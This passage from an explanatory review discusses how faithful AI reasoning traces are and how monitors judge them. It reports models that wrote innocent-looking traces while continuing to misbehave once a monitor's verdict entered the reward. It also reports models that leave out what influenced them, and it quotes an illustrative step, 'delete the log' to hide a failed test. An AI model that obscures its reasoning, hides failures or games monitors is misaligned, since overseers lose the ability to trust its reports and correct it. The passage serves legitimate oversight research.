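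Using the logical graph to explain the model's behaviour can cause problems. TRUST, for example, labels a failed segment as the root of later errors and has the model rewrite everything downstream. If the model's answer did not come from that segment, the rewritten text may lead to the same wrong answer. To find out what caused an answer, developers have to rerun the model with the segment changed, which requires access to the model.

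Language models were also poor at finding the important steps by reading. Du and colleagues trained several to do this. In traces with right answers, only 8% to 16% of the steps these models ranked highest had mattered, although about 72% was achievable.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

Li, Ma and colleagues call a behaviour monitorable if a particular monitor detects it in new cases more accurately than a simple baseline does. They use two case studies to argue that evidence of a trace's faithfulness doesn't establish that a behaviour is monitorable, and that a monitor's success doesn't establish that the trace is faithful.

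In the first, models looked for security flaws in computer code. The team found a pattern in one model's internal activity that corresponded to its written claim that a flaw existed. Removing the pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. A jury of three OpenAI models graded the analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect, using the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer. Its grades were right 42% of the time, while grading everything "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across the analyses written by three models, the jury recognised only four of the 34 incorrect ones.

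The jury unanimously accepted one of these analyses, which wrongly claimed that hidden null characters in a piece of text would make a program underestimate the space it needed. The functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the first null character, so the space was sufficient. A more faithful trace would not have helped, because the jury already had all the information it needed to reject the claim.

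This case is weaker evidence of faithfulness. The effect of removing the pattern was at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.051), and it shows at most that one part of the trace reflects something the model used. The case does show that a monitor can fail for reasons other than a flaw in the trace.

The second case study used the hints about an expert's opinion. The hint had swayed the model in half of the 22 test cases, and a monitor given the correct answer classified all 22 correctly. But a rule based only on the final answer would have done equally well, so the monitor's perfect score provides no evidence about the trace. Seven attempts to locate the hint's effect inside the model failed.

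### Certifying, training and judging

How much any of this matters depends on the purpose of the audit.

If the purpose is to certify a result, how the model produced the text often doesn't matter. A proof with no gaps establishes its theorem whether the model reasoned its way to it, remembered it or guessed the answer first. The same is true of the stroke score, if the patient's details are right. But this certifies only that answer. A model that recognises textbook patients could produce a long run of valid traces and then fail on an unusual patient.

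A trace is harder to certify when sound arguments exist on both sides. Suppose a doctor asks which of two similar drugs to prescribe and mentions that a professor prefers the first. The model might argue for the first drug without mentioning the professor, and every segment would pass because every statement is true, even though the model could have argued equally well for the second. The doctor would learn more by asking again without the professor's opinion and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

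Valid steps are useful for training a model even when they are not faithful. On problems with 20 operations, Puduppully and colleagues' model trained on valid traces got 83% right, while the one trained without traces got 18%. But verdicts on segments are an imperfect reward. Li, Yang and colleagues warn that such verdicts can reward a model for fluent text it writes after settling on an answer. The verdicts can also teach the model what auditors like to read. Barez and colleagues cite an OpenAI experiment in which a monitor's verdict on the trace became part of the reward, and models learned to write innocent-looking traces while continuing to misbehave.

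A developer who also wants to judge a model's intentions should therefore keep that audit out of the training reward. The auditor also has to ask what the model is trying to do, which may require reading many segments together. An auditor who checks only local validity would pass "The log would reveal the failed test, so delete the log", because that step follows from the aim of hiding the failure.

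A trace is much better evidence that a model misbehaved than that it didn't. If a model writes that it will cheat and then does so, the trace is useful even if it leaves out some of what happened inside the model. A trace with no sign of misbehaviour is weaker evidence, because the hint experiments show that models often leave out what influenced them. Such a trace is more reassuring when the misbehaviour would take difficult planning, since the model may then need to write the plan down. Developers can measure how much reassurance these traces provide by giving monitors traces from models known to have misbehaved and counting how many they catch.

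Li, Ma and colleagues propose that anyone who reports such a result should state which uses it supports. Their example is a university that wants to know whether a tutoring assistant gives in to false claims of authority. Their second case study supports using the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but not showing students the trace as an account of how the assistant reached its answer.
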